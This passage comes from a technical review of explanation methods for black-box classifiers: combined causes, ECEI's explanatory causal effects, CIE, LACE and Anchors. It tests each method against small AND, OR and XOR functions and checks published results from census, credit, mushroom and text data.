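People with degrees get a high-income prediction 60% of the time, compared with 50% for those without. A standard test gives a p-value of 0.057, just above the threshold of 0.05 that Ma and colleagues use to identify causes. The figures for profession are the same, so the first step identifies neither as a cause. For the two combined, the rates are 70% and 50%, which gives a p-value of 0.001. The pair also passes the redundancy check, with a p-value of 0.006 against a threshold of 0.01, so the method reports it as a combined cause.

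With 720 records and the same percentages, each input has a p-value of 0.007. The method now reports two single causes and no combined cause, although the model has not changed.

More data do not help a search for single causes if the problem is a failure of faithfulness, the assumption that every independence in the data follows from the graph. The graph of XOR has an arrow from each input to the output, so it does not imply that either input is independent of the output, but an exact balance in the data makes each of them independent. HITON-PC starts from inputs that are individually associated with the outcome, so it never considers either one. The multi-level method succeeds because the pair is associated with the output, which is 0 whenever both inputs are 1 and is 1 in two thirds of the remaining records.

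That success depends on the balance being exact, or close enough that the tests don't detect the imbalance. Suppose x1 is 1 in 60% of records, while x2 is still 1 in half of them. The output is then 1 in 40% of the records where x2 is 1, and in 60% of those where x2 is 0. With enough data, the first step finds x2 and removes it from the inputs available for pairing, so the pair is no longer a candidate. The first step misses x1, which is still independent of the output. The final report therefore lists only x2, although the model uses both inputs.

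A parent can also be missing from the table. For example, a classifier may use exact age when the analyst's items record only whether someone is under 30 or over 60. A combination such as "married and not a student" may then predict the model's output because it carries some of the missing information about age, even if the model ignores both marital status and student status.

### What the concept is still good for

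A combined cause in Ma and colleagues' sense is therefore different from an interaction, and also from a sufficient cause interaction. The table compares the three for the four small functions, with independent inputs, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and plenty of data:

| Function | Second difference | Sufficient cause interaction for output 1 | Combined cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | x1 with x2 | none |
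| OR | −1 | none | none |
| XOR | −2 | x1 without x2, and x2 without x1 | x1 with x2 |
| Additive | 0 | none | none |

The AND function best fits the story of the stub and the inflammable material, but it has no combined cause when there are enough records. Each input changes the average output by 1/2, so the first step finds both as single causes. An analyst who wants to know whether the two conditions must hold together has to test for that separately and should include the single causes in the test.

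Combined causes are more useful as a warning. If a pair matters but the single-variable tests found nothing, those tests have probably missed at least one parent. With data about patients or voters, the analyst would naturally collect more records or test each component again while holding the other fixed. With a classifier, the analyst can run the model on records that contain the pair and switch off one value at a time. If the class changes, the model uses that input, even if the single-variable tests missed it. If the class never changes in any record, the pair is probably a proxy for something else that the model uses.

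The combination can also be the clearest way to describe what the model does, even when both components are parents. An applicant learns more from "approved because of a steady job together with a clean record" than from two separate causes. Li and colleagues' 2022 method for explaining classifiers uses combined variables in this way and ranks them alongside single inputs.

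## Ranking single and combined variables by explanatory causal effect

Li and colleagues rank single inputs and combinations together by one measure, the explanatory causal effect (ECE). ECE is the change in the probability of a predicted class when one yes/no variable switches from 0 to 1 and the others stay fixed. Their ranking algorithm is called ECEI.

### The effect of one input

The definition describes an ideal experiment. Somebody fixes every input except Xᵢ at chosen values x′, then sets Xᵢ first to 1 and then to 0:

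ECE(Xᵢ, Y | x′) = P(y | do(Xᵢ = 1), do(X′ = x′)) − P(y | do(Xᵢ = 0), do(X′ = x′))

Y is the model's prediction, y is the class of interest, and X′ stands for all the inputs except Xᵢ. Theorem 1 in the paper shows how to get the same number without an experiment, from a table of inputs and predictions. If Xᵢ is a parent of the prediction, and the other parents have the values p′, then

ECE(Xᵢ, Y | x′) = P(y | Xᵢ = 1, p′) − P(y | Xᵢ = 0, p′)

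If Xᵢ is not a parent, its ECE is 0. The theorem needs four assumptions:

- the Markov condition holds;
- faithfulness holds;
- no two variables share a cause that is missing from the table;
- the prediction has no effects among the inputs.

The proof first uses the Markov condition to drop the inputs that are not parents of the prediction. It then replaces "set to" with "observed to be" for one parent at a time. This replacement is valid because, with the other parents fixed, a parent can be associated with the prediction only through its arrow to the prediction.

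In the earlier table of 200 people, profession has an effect of 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Having a degree has an effect of 0, although people with degrees got high-income predictions twice as often as people without.

For a global explanation, Li and colleagues average the effect over the values of the other parents, weighted by how common those values are:

average ECE(Xᵢ, Y) = Σ [P(y | Xᵢ = 1, p′) − P(y | Xᵢ = 0, p′)] · P(p′)

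They call an input an explanatory cause if the absolute value of this average is at least ε, a small positive number the analyst chooses. A parent can fail this test, as both inputs of XOR do when each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Local explanations therefore start from all the parents, including those with no average effect.

### From a table of predictions to a ranking

ECEI takes a table of yes/no inputs with the model's predictions, a minimum support, a maximum length for combinations and a value for ε. It then works as follows:

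1. Find the parents of the prediction with PC-Select, an existing algorithm similar to HITON-PC.
2. Estimate the average ECE of each parent.
3. Find the closed frequent itemsets up to the maximum length.
4. Keep those that meet the definition of a combined cause or an interaction.
5. Add them to the parents, to form an "extended parent set".
6. Recalculate the average effect of everything in this set, without holding fixed any variable that overlaps with the one under study.
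7. Remove combinations that barely improve on their components.
8. Rank what remains, which gives the global explanation.
9. For a local explanation, recalculate the effects with the other variables fixed at one record's values, and rank again.

The sixth step is necessary because a combination and its components cannot vary independently. In the example of the bank that approves only applicants with both a steady job and a clean record, an analyst who fixed "job and clean record" at 1 while estimating the effect of having a job would have no applicants without a job for comparison. Li and colleagues therefore treat a combination and its components as alternative explanations and calculate their effects separately.

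With fair, independent inputs, the bank's rule gives these effects on approval:

| Variable switched from 0 to 1 | Global effect | Local effect for an applicant with a job and a bad record |
|---|---|---|
| Job and clean record together | 1 | 1 |
| Clean record | 0.5 | 1 |
| Steady job | 0.5 | 0 |

The local column shows the applicant that a clean record would secure the loan and that the job makes no difference while the record is bad. Unlike Shapley values, these effects can't be added up. The three global effects sum to 2, but the chance of approval can rise by at most 1.

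Step 6 can also leave too few records in each group. A common remedy is to compare records with similar propensity scores. A record's propensity score is the estimated probability that it has Xᵢ = 1 given its other values. Li and colleagues decided against this because it needs a separate regression model for every variable. They instead hold fixed only the most closely associated variables, so any other variable that differs between the two groups can distort the estimate.

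The search for parents takes most of the running time. With m inputs, the number of tests grows roughly as m^l, where l is the largest number of inputs held fixed in one test, usually between three and six. For 100 inputs, this means on the order of a million tests at l = 3 and a trillion at l = 6.

### What the definitions let through

Li and colleagues define two kinds of combination, distinguished by whether they contain a parent. A combined cause (Definition 11) consists only of non-parents and has an average effect when all the parents are fixed. The printed definition requires the absolute value of this effect to be "≥ 0", which is true of every absolute value. They must mean a positive threshold, presumably ε.

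Even with that correction, a perfect search for parents would leave no combined causes to find, because combinations of non-parents have no effect once the parents are fixed. If ECEI reports one, either the search has missed a parent or the effect estimate is wrong.

Li and colleagues (Definition 12) call a combination an interaction if it contains at least one parent and its average effect is larger in absolute value than that of its strongest parent. The parents outside the combination stay fixed. The next table applies this definition to the four small functions from earlier and to a new one, where the chance of class 1 is P = 0.1 + 0.3·x1 + 0.3·x2 and unrelated inputs determine the rest. In every case, the inputs are fair and independent, and the search has found both parents.

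| Function | Effects of x1 and x2 | Combination | Its effect | Interaction by Definition 12 | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.5, 0.5 | (1,1) | 1 − 0 = 1 | yes | 1 |
| XOR | 0, 0 | (1,0) | 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 | yes | −2 |
| OR | 0.5, 0.5 | (1,1) | 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 | no | −1 |
| OR | 0.5, 0.5 | (0,0) | 0 − 1 = −1 | yes | −1 |
| Additive | 0.5, −0.5 | (1,0) | 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 | yes | 0 |
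| New function P | 0.3, 0.3 | (1,1) | 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 | yes | 0 |

The ranking is correct for AND. For XOR, the pair has an effect of 2/3 although neither input has an average effect, which is why the ranking should include combinations. But PC-Select, like HITON-PC, would fail to find both parents of XOR, so in practice ECEI would report the pair as a combined cause, not an interaction.

XOR also shows a problem with local explanations. When both values of each input are meaningful, ECEI keeps only the combination with the largest effect for each set of inputs. In XOR, (1,0) and (0,1) tie, so suppose ECEI keeps (1,0). The model predicts class 1 for a record with the values (0,1), but the only available explanation is that "x1 = 1 and x2 = 0" does not hold. ECEI calculates that this counts against class 1 by 2/3.

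The results for the last two functions are false positives. In the new function, each input adds 0.3 regardless of the other, so there is no interaction in the usual sense. The pair still scores 0.4 because the records without it include those that meet neither condition, which lowers their average to (0.1 + 0.4 + 0.4)/3 = 0.3. By contrast, a single input's score includes only its own contribution.

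This happens often. Suppose two independent inputs add a and b to the probability, with a the larger. The pair (1,1) qualifies as an interaction whenever

b > a · P(x1 = 1)

where x1 is the stronger input. If x1 is 1 in half the records, any partner with more than half its effect will do. If x1 is 1 in only 10%, a partner with more than a tenth of its effect is enough.

Longer combinations of separate effects score higher still. Suppose four fair, independent inputs each add 0.2 to a starting probability of 0.1:

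| Conditions in the combination | Support | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.200 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.267 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 0.343 |
| 4 | 6.25% | 0.427 |

Each added condition raises the effect by at least 0.067, so requiring a minimum improvement of 0.05 would remove none of these combinations. The longest combination would rank first unless a limit on support or length excluded it.

With OR, by contrast, the pair (1,1) has a smaller effect than either input, because most records without the pair still meet one of the conditions. The interaction is visible only in (0,0), where both values are absent. This matters for text, because Li and colleagues leave out absent words. If a classifier assigns a document to a class when it contains "car" or "automobile", and each word occurs independently in half the documents, ECEI would report no interaction between them.

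The effect of a combination is also hard to interpret. Switching a single input from 1 to 0 is one change, but a pair of values can be absent in three ways and a triple in seven. The effect compares records that have the combination with all those that lack it, so it depends on how common each alternative is in the data. In XOR, the effect of (1,0) is 2/3 with fair inputs. If 90% of the records without this pair had the values (0,1), which also give an output of 1, the effect would fall to 0.1 even though the model had not changed.

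Li and colleagues' "interaction" is therefore best read as a combination of variables that separates the model's predictions more sharply than its strongest component does. Such combinations can be useful in a summary, but an analyst who wants to know whether the inputs interact must also calculate the second difference.

### Census records, loans and mushrooms

Li and colleagues applied ECEI to random forests trained on three datasets: the Adult census extract, the German credit data, and a collection of mushrooms described by appearance and smell. Positive effects below favour predictions of high income, good credit or an edible mushroom.

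| Data set | Three strongest inputs | Combination, with its rank |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | married 0.382, degree 0.322, under 30 −0.262 | female, not self-employed, US national: 0.187 (8th) |
| German credit | overdrawn account −0.255, small loan 0.184, short loan 0.170 | no other debtors or guarantors, skilled job, foreign worker: 0.029 (10th) |
| Mushroom | no odour 0.796, narrow gills −0.586, no bruises −0.509 | smooth stalk below the ring, one ring: 0.346 (5th) |

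They conclude from the census result that American women employed by governments or private companies are likely to have high salaries. An effect of 0.187 does not show this, because it is a difference between two groups with other variables held fixed. Only 24% of people in the extract earned over $50,000. If 10% of the comparison group earned that much, an increase of 18.7 points would still leave most of these women below that income.

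They also describe skilled foreign workers with no other debtors as a group that mostly has good credit. The effect of this combination is only 2.9 percentage points, and the data set has 1,000 records. Even if the combination split the records into two equal groups, the standard error of the difference could be as high as 3.2 points. The published rankings give no margins of error.

The same combination matters more in the explanation of one applicant, whom the forest placed in the good-credit class:

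| Condition that holds for this applicant | Effect on "good credit" |
|---|---|
| Account not overdrawn | 0.389 |
| Owns a house | 0.262 |
| No other debtors or guarantors, skilled job, foreign worker | 0.152 |
| Skilled job, foreign worker, first telephone category | −0.131 |
| No critical account or other existing credits | −0.130 |

Two of these combinations contain both "skilled job" and "foreign worker", yet one counts for good credit and the other against it. An applicant could not tell from this list whether being a skilled foreign worker helped.

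The shared conditions may not matter. Suppose having no other debtors adds 0.2 to the chance of good credit, the telephone category subtracts 0.2, and being a skilled foreign worker has no effect. If all three are independent and true of half the applicants, the two combinations have effects of 0.133 and −0.133. The sign of each combination's effect then comes from the condition the two don't share. This could happen only if the search missed both the debtors and telephone inputs as parents, since otherwise their single effects of 0.2 would rank above the combinations. The published figures do not show whether this happened.

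In the mushroom data, the five largest effects for one specimen are 0.893, 0.794, 0.783, 0.757 and 0.440. The fifth is the effect of a combination of stalk shape and stalk surface. The five effects add up to almost 3.7, so the features must largely duplicate one another as evidence that the mushroom is edible.

LIME weighted this mushroom's odour heavily as evidence against the prediction. Li and colleagues call that explanation inconsistent and point out that the odour is missing from their own top five. But there can be evidence both for and against a prediction. The absence of odour is the strongest sign of an edible mushroom in their global ranking, so it would not be surprising if an odour counted against a mushroom being edible. Their list for the loan applicant also contains two conditions that count against the prediction.

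### Words and faces

For text and images, Li and colleagues first use LIME to turn the input into yes/no variables, each recording whether a particular word or patch of similar neighbouring pixels is present.

The text example comes from the 20 Newsgroups collection of online posts. A random forest assigned one post to a Christian discussion group, and ECEI ranked the reasons as follows:

| Words present | Effect |
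|---|---|
| rutgers | 0.0326 |
| jesus, god | 0.0287 |
| indiana, god | 0.0273 |
| indiana, jesus | 0.0267 |
| athos | 0.0266 |

Li and colleagues call these explanations reasonable and consistent with LIME's. But Rutgers and Indiana are American universities, and "athos" looks like the name of a computer, so these words probably come from e-mail addresses and not from what posters wrote about religion. If so, the forest partly classifies posts by where they come from, and would do worse on posts from elsewhere.

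The pairs add less than they appear to. ECEI lists every pair of "indiana", "jesus" and "god", and these fill three of the five places. The effects are also so similar that their order means little.

The image example is a photograph from the Olivetti face collection. ECEI and LIME gave the same four most important patches. Li and colleagues call ECEI's fifth patch meaningful, but this is their own judgement from looking at the picture.

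### Agreement as evidence

Li and colleagues evaluated ECEI mainly by comparing it with other methods. For the global rankings, they used the coefficients of a logistic regression (a linear model for predicting classes) and permutation importance, which measures how much accuracy a model loses when one input's values are shuffled among the records. For single predictions, they used LIME and Shapley values. The table shows how many of ECEI's top single inputs were also at the top of the other methods' lists.

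| Compared with | Adult | German credit | Mushroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (global) | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 4 |
| Permutation importance (global) | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 4 |
| LIME (local) | 4 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 4 |
| Shapley values (local) | 4 of 5 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 4 |

This shows that ECEI's single-input rankings do not differ greatly from those of the four other methods. It does not test the combinations, because none of the other methods produces them. A disagreement could not have counted against ECEI either, because Li and colleagues set out to explain why any differences were reasonable and desirable. They acknowledge that evaluating explanations is very difficult.

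A harder test would use a model whose interactions are known. *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations* (2024) does this with iSHAP, which divides the inputs of one prediction into groups whose members interact and scores each group. iSHAP recovered the true interactions in synthetic data, and it uses a statistical test to avoid reporting spurious ones. On real data, its explanations generally reproduced the model's predictions more accurately than those of existing methods. ECEI could be tested in the same ways, and a good first case would be a function such as P, which has two separate effects and no interaction. No independent test of ECEI's combined variables appears to have been published.

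### Recorded predictions or direct queries

ECEI estimates the effect of changing an input by comparing records in which that input already differs. Most causal questions allow nothing better, but a classifier is a program, so anyone who can run it can carry out the experiment in the definition of ECE by changing the input and observing the output. *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models* (2020) presents an earlier method for estimating the effects of inputs on a model's output, which relies on being able to run the model in this way.

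For a single prediction, a direct query gives a much clearer answer. A trained forest always returns the same class for the same inputs, so with every parent fixed, each probability in Theorem 1 is 0 or 1 and the ECE can only be −1, 0 or 1. But for one unmarried person in the census data, Li and colleagues report that being unmarried contributed 0.307 to the low-income prediction. The records behind this figure must have differed in something the forest uses, so the figure is an average over broadly similar people. Running the forest twice on this person's record, once as married and once as unmarried, would show whether marriage changes the predicted class.

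Querying the model also takes far less data. If every combination of values is possible, the 14 census inputs allow 16,384 records, with an average of three people for each. But four runs of the model are enough to calculate the second difference for two inputs in a given record.

The usual objection is that queries can involve unrealistic inputs. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, point out that methods that search for the smallest change that would alter a decision assume that features are independent, which they usually aren't. In the census data, changing "under 30" to yes for someone over 60 describes a person who cannot exist. The forest will still return a class for this input, but there is no reason to care about the result.

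Recorded data avoid such cases but leave the question unanswered. In *Modeling and Discovering Direct Causes for Predictive Models*, Chen and Bhatia (2024) prove that an input is a direct cause of the prediction exactly when the two remain dependent with all other inputs held fixed, provided that every combination of input values has some chance of occurring. The two age inputs in the census data violate this condition.

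An analyst who can run the model can deal with the objection more simply by starting from real records, switching one value at a time, and discarding any altered record that matches no combination of values in the data.

Recorded predictions are still valuable when an outsider, such as an auditor, has a log of decisions but no access to the model, or when the conditions in the explanation are not inputs to the model. For example, Sani and colleagues study classifiers that take the pixels of bird photographs and chest X-rays as input. They want to explain the predictions by features that people have labelled in each image, such as wing colour or fluid around the lungs. No single input value controls a feature like "red wings", so they search for a causal graph that links the labels to the recorded predictions.

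Their graph can contain three kinds of link between a feature and the prediction: the feature is a cause, the two share an unmeasured cause, or the data can't rule out either possibility. They add that simulating interventions directly, where possible, may be more informative.

Li and colleagues list hidden variables and noise in the variables as limitations of their method. Hidden variables are a less serious problem if the table contains every input that the model uses. Chen and Bhatia allow hidden causes that link the inputs to one another, since only the inputs can affect a prediction. They also warn against drawing the graph as if the prediction were the real outcome. In their example, a model predicts a patient's symptom from age, disease and prescription. A doctor might prescribe a drug because of a symptom, but in the model the prescription is a possible cause of the *predicted* symptom.

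Their theory also explains why the search for parents can fail. Testing each input with all the others fixed would find both inputs of XOR, but with 100 yes/no inputs to hold fixed, it would take at least 2^100 records to see each combination once. Practical searches therefore hold smaller sets of inputs fixed, which is safe only if every direct cause stays associated with the prediction whichever other inputs are fixed. Chen and Bhatia call this condition weak faithfulness, and the fair XOR function violates it.

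### The 2023 follow-up

A year later, Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) took the other approach in *Linking a predictive model to causal effect estimation*, running a model to estimate how changing one feature would affect the real outcome, not just the prediction. Their algorithm, MODE, finds the parents of the outcome, trains a model on those parents alone, and then switches one input at a time to see how the prediction changes.

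They prove that these changes are causal effects if the table contains every direct cause of the outcome and nothing the outcome affects, and if the model reproduces the true probabilities. They also assume the Markov condition and faithfulness. This is a weaker requirement than in the 2022 paper because other variables can be hidden.

The tests use synthetic data with known effects. In one design with 20,000 records, six kinds of model had average biases of 29 to 31 when trained on all the variables, but only 3 to 5 when trained on the parents. With the parents as inputs, methods designed to estimate causal effects did about equally well.

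These tests provide no evidence about interactions because the outcome is additive, with each of its four causes adding 1.5 whatever the values of the others. MODE also has no combined variables, so it could not have reported an interaction even if there had been one.

Yet the paper's German credit example clearly contains interactions. A random forest predicts bad credit for one person with 95% probability, and Li and colleagues list three changes that would each reverse this:

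| Single change | New probability of good credit | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Raise savings above 100 marks | 98% | 0.93 |
| Own a house | 93% | 0.88 |
| Have other existing credits | 90% | 0.85 |

The probability of good credit starts at 0.05, so all three changes together can add at most 0.95, although their separate effects sum to 2.66. For savings and the house, the second difference is at most 1 − 0.98 − 0.93 + 0.05 = −0.86, even if making both changes guaranteed good credit. The two changes are therefore close substitutes, as in a logical OR. For this person, any one of the three changes would be enough to change the prediction, and a second would add very little.

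## Mining conditions from a model's predictions

Li and colleagues' method picks its candidate combinations from the inputs, before using any predictions. Other methods first run the black box on a set of records, label each record with the predicted class, and then search for conditions associated with each class. This search requires a measure of how strongly a condition is associated with a class, and pattern mining has two such measures.

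### Confidence and lift

An itemset's confidence for a class is the share of the records it covers that the model assigns to that class. Pastor gives the usual formula, which divides the support of the itemset and the class together by the support of the itemset alone. In the earlier invented table of 200 people, 80 have both a degree and a profession, and the model predicts a high income for 48 of them, so the confidence is 48/80, or 0.6.

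Whether 0.6 is high depends on how common the class is. The model predicts a high income for 75 of the 200 people, or 37.5%. Lift divides the confidence by this share:

lift = P(class | itemset) / P(class) = 0.6 / 0.375 = 1.6

A lift of 1 means that the class is no more common among the covered records than in the whole table. Neither confidence nor lift shows that every condition in the itemset matters. For example, "Profession" alone also has a confidence of 0.6 and a lift of 1.6, because this model does not use degrees.

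### Confident Itemsets Explanation

Moradi and Samwald (2020), in *Post-hoc explanation of black-box classifiers using confident itemsets*, object to explanations built from frequent itemsets. A value can be rare in the whole data set and still almost settle the prediction in one class, and a minimum support would discard it. Text suffers most, because the most frequent words rarely distinguish one topic from another. Their method, Confident Itemsets Explanation (CIE), therefore replaces the minimum support with a minimum confidence. It treats each class separately:

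1. Cut numeric inputs into ranges chosen by the user, and turn every value into an item.
2. Keep the items whose confidence for the class reaches the threshold.
3. Join kept itemsets of the same size that differ in one item.
4. Keep the larger itemset if it reaches the threshold and all its subsets do too.
5. Go on until the itemsets reach a maximum size or no new ones pass.

The formula in the paper does not match its name:

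Confidence(itemset, class) = P(itemset | class) / P(itemset)

This ratio is called lift, and for the pair in the table of 200 people it is (48/75) / (80/200) = 1.6. The published values, however, look like confidences, since none exceeds 1. One list comes from a neural network that sorts questions into 50 topics. For the topic "substance", the list contains 14 words and six pairs of words, each with the share of the topic's questions that contain it. The shares are about 1/34, 2/34 and 4/34, so the network probably put 34 questions in this topic. "Saliva" has a value of 1, which is the correct confidence for a word that occurs in no other topic. If the 34 questions came from the full set of about 6,000, its lift would be about 176.

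A few values don't work as confidences either. "Solid" seems to occur in one of the 34 questions, so its confidence could be 1, 1/2 or 1/3, but the list gives 0.78.

The list also shows the drawback of having no minimum frequency. Fifteen of its 20 itemsets each seem to occur in only one question on the topic. A word that occurs only once in the data always has a confidence of 1 for the class of that question, whether or not the network uses the word.

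### What the subset rule removes

Step 4 copies the check that Apriori makes on support. But adding a condition, which never raises support, can raise confidence, and in a joint effect it does exactly that. With fair, independent inputs, the small functions from earlier give these values:

| Function and class | Pair (x1, x2) | Confidence of each item | Confidence of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR, class 1 | (1,0) | 0.5 | 1 |
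| AND, class 1 | (1,1) | 0.5 | 1 |
| OR, class 0 | (0,0) | 0.5 | 1 |
| OR, class 1 | (1,1) | 1 | 1 |

At any confidence threshold above 0.5, CIE drops the single items in the first three rows and so never forms their pairs, although each pair determines the class. It does form the pair in the last row, where either item alone is enough and the pair adds nothing. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would let CIE form the missing pairs, but it would still miss an AND of three inputs, whose single items have a confidence of only 0.25.

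The printed formula would do better here. Each XOR item has a lift of 1 and the pair has a lift of 2, so a lift threshold of 0.7 would keep all of them, but it would also keep every item unrelated to the class.

The published lists match what this rule would produce. Five of the six word pairs contain a word that has a value of 1 by itself, so the second word cannot improve on it. Moradi and Samwald also list seven combinations for low income in the Adult census data, and none beats its best single item by more than 2.2 percentage points. One combines "some college" with a range of the numeric education code that covers the same people.

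Ordinary rule mining avoids the problem because, as Pastor describes it, the program first finds all itemsets that reach a minimum support and only then computes their confidence. Each XOR pair has a support of 25%, so it passes. An analyst who also wants rare conditions can lower the minimum support, but the search will take longer.

### Scoring a prediction and summarising a class

To explain one record, CIE adds up, for each class, the confidences of the confident itemsets that occur in the record. The class with the highest total is CIE's prediction, which may differ from the black box's. For "Where is Mile High Stadium?", the word "where" contributes 0.888 to a location class, "stadium" 0.666 and the two together another 1.0. "Mile" contributes 0.666 to a class of questions about counts. Showing the runner-up class lets the reader see how ambiguous the case was, which is an advantage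 over a single list of scores. But CIE counts the pair in addition to each of its words, so a class can raise its total simply by having many overlapping itemsets.

Adding up confidences also favours common classes. Moradi and Samwald give the example of a man who earned over $50,000 but whom a neural network classified as low-income. The table adds each condition's lift, assuming that the network predicts low income as often as it occurs in the data (76.1%).

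| Condition | Counts towards | Confidence | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education code 9 to 12 | low income | 0.818 | 1.08 |
| No capital loss | low income | 0.774 | 1.02 |
| US national | low income | 0.755 | 0.99 |
| Academic associate degree | low income | 0.752 | 0.99 |
| Capital gain above 1,000 | high income | 0.625 | 2.61 |
| Self-employed, incorporated | high income | 0.536 | 2.24 |

The confidences add up to 3.10 for low income and 1.16 for high income, so CIE predicts low income, as the network does. The lifts add up to 4.07 for low income and 4.85 for high income, so using them instead would reverse the result, as it would whenever the network puts more than about 73% of people in the low-income class. Two of the four conditions CIE gives as reasons for low income have a lift below 1, which means that people who meet them are slightly less likely than average to be in that class.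 CIE reproduces the prediction here mainly because most people are in the low-income class. A reader who wants to know what distinguished this man from other people would learn more from the lifts.

To explain a whole class, CIE chooses a short list from all the confident itemsets. It maximises a weighted sum of six scores, which reward high fidelity, wide coverage of the class, few itemsets, few items in total, a low maximum itemset length and few itemsets that share an item. Cross-validation sets the weights, and the user sets limits on the three measures of length. The search starts with the best single itemset, then deletes or exchanges itemsets as long as this raises the sum by enough. The penalty for shared items makes a combination less likely to appear beside its own parts, so readers are less likely to be able to compare them.

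### How well CIE copies the black box

Moradi and Samwald tested CIE on three tabular datasets and three text datasets. The black boxes were a neural network, a support vector machine and gradient boosting for the tabular data, and a recurrent neural network for the text. They compared CIE mainly with LIME and MUSE (Model Understanding through Subspace Explanations), which builds rules from frequent itemsets. The next table shows the share of individual predictions that each method's explanations reproduced, averaged over the three black boxes for the tabular datasets.

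| Data set | CIE | LIME | MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.904 | 0.847 | 0.874 |
| Compas (risk of reoffending) | 0.901 | 0.820 | 0.866 |
| Thyroid disease | 0.880 | 0.883 | 0.819 |
| TREC (question topics) | 0.925 | 0.859 | 0.754 |
| Film reviews | 0.891 | 0.840 | 0.722 |
| Text-message spam | 0.910 | 0.832 | 0.731 |

In the abstract, Moradi and Samwald claim improvements of 9.3% in descriptive accuracy (another name for fidelity) and 8.8% in interpretability, without specifying which comparisons produce these figures. On average over the six data sets, CIE is 5.5 points ahead of LIME and 10.8 ahead of MUSE. Much of the lead over MUSE comes from text, for which Moradi and Samwald had to adapt MUSE themselves. For summaries of whole classes, CIE's lead over MUSE on tabular data shrinks to about one point, and LIME again does best on the thyroid data.

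These numbers also need a baseline for comparison. Predicting "low income" for every person in the census data would probably match the network's predictions about three quarters of the time.

The CIE study measured interpretability by counting how many itemsets an explanation needed to reach a given fidelity. On the TREC questions, CIE needed 40 itemsets to reproduce 76% of predictions, while LIME needed 70 and MUSE 80. Twenty researchers and postgraduates in AI or related fields also rated, from 1 to 5, how easy explanations of 18 predictions were to understand and draw conclusions from. CIE averaged 3.41, LIME 2.83 and MUSE 1.74. Nobody checked whether the participants' conclusions about the model were right. No later independent test of CIE seems to exist.

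### LACE: omitting a rule's attributes together

CIE measures how often conditions and classes occur together. LACE (Local Agnostic attribute Contribution Explanation) also measures what the model does without the conditions. *Deriving Local Internal Logic for Black Box Models* (Pastor, 2018) described an early version, and *Enhancing Interpretability of Black Box Models by means of Local Rules* (Pastor and Baralis, 2019) summarised the method under its present name.

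LACE takes the training records most similar to the one it has to explain, labels them with the black box's predictions, and trains a rule-based classifier on them. From the resulting rules it keeps those whose conditions the record meets. For the set S of attributes in a rule, the prediction difference is

δ(S) = P(class | whole record) − P(class | record without S)

As with Shapley values, "without S" means averaging the model's predictions while the attributes in S take values from other records. LACE computes the difference for each single attribute, each rule and the union of all the rules. With d attributes and h rules, this requires d + h + 1 sets rather than all 2^d subsets.

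The standard example is monk-1, an artificial data set with six attributes, a to f. The class is 1 if a = b or if e = 1, and 0 otherwise. Take a record with a = 3, b = 3 and e = 1. Both reasons hold, and for a neural network trained on these data LACE finds both rules, {a = 3, b = 3} and {e = 1}. A model that had learned the concept perfectly would give the following differences, if all combinations of values are equally common (a and b have three values each, e has four):

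| Attributes omitted | Probability of class 1 | Prediction difference |
|---|---|---|
| a, or b, or both | 1 | 0 |
| e | 1 | 0 |
| a, b and e | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Omitting either reason changes nothing because the other remains. Only omitting all three attributes together has an effect, so LACE includes the union of the rules. In Pastor's thesis, the neural network behaves almost exactly like this. A naive Bayes classifier, which treats the inputs as independent, also puts the record in class 1, but for this model LACE finds only {e = 1}. The model did not learn that a and b matter together, so the explanation correctly leaves them out.

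Pastor and Baralis use a record with a = 1, b = 2 and e = 3, which belongs to class 0. It stays in that class only if a and b differ and e is not 1, so omitting any one of the three attributes changes the prediction. On the same assumptions, the difference is 1/3 for omitting a, 1/3 for b, 1/4 for e and 1/2 for all three together.

A large joint difference is not yet an interaction. At the record (1,0), omitting both inputs lowers the output by 0.5 in XOR and by 0.5 in the additive function. The single differences separate the two, because they are 0.5 each in XOR and 0.25 each in the additive function. In general, for two attributes or groups of attributes A and B,

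second difference = δ(A) + δ(B) − δ(A and B)

which gives 0.5 for XOR, 0 for the additive function and −0.5 for the two reasons in monk-1. LACE prints the three numbers next to each other when a rule has two conditions, so the reader only has to do the subtraction.

LACE needs enough neighbours to produce reliable rules, but not so many that the rules no longer describe the record's surroundings. It checks whether omitting all the attributes in the rules together has nearly the same effect on the prediction as omitting every attribute. If the two effects differ by 0.02 or more, LACE repeats the process with more neighbours until the difference falls below 0.02 or starts to grow, or the neighbourhood becomes too large.

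Pastor compared LACE with Anchors, a method that explains each prediction by a single rule. The table shows how often each method returned exactly the right set of attributes.

| Test | LACE | Anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Four artificial data sets, random forest | 100% | 41.75% |
| Four artificial data sets, neural network | 100% | 39.25% |
| COMPAS with a planted rule, random forest | 85.7% | 77.35% |
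| COMPAS, decision trees two to six levels deep | 39.4% | 27.0% |

In each artificial data set, two inputs together determine the class and the rest are noise. In one of these data sets, the class is in effect an XOR of the two inputs, so LACE finds the kind of pair that CIE misses. For the third test, Pastor picked 20 random itemsets of two or three items, gave all training records that matched an itemset the same class, and checked whether the explanations recovered that itemset.

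LACE has an advantage in this comparison because it may return several rules and needs only one of them to be right. The decision-tree test would also count a method as wrong for leaving out unnecessary conditions, because it takes the whole path through the tree as the correct answer. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025) point out in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* that such paths can contain many conditions the prediction doesn't need.

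### Anchors: conditions that hold a prediction in place

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) point out in *Anchors* that readers can misapply a LIME explanation to other inputs. For example, LIME gives "not" a positive influence in "This movie is not bad", and a reader might wrongly assume the same for "This movie is not very good". An anchor gives the conditions under which the explanation applies. For the first sentence, the anchor is {not, bad}, which means that if both words are present, the model will almost always predict a positive review, whatever the other words are.

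An anchor A has to hold for the record x. Its quality depends on two numbers, which the method estimates from altered copies z of the record:

precision(A) = P(model(z) = model(x) | A holds for z)

coverage(A) = P(A holds for z)

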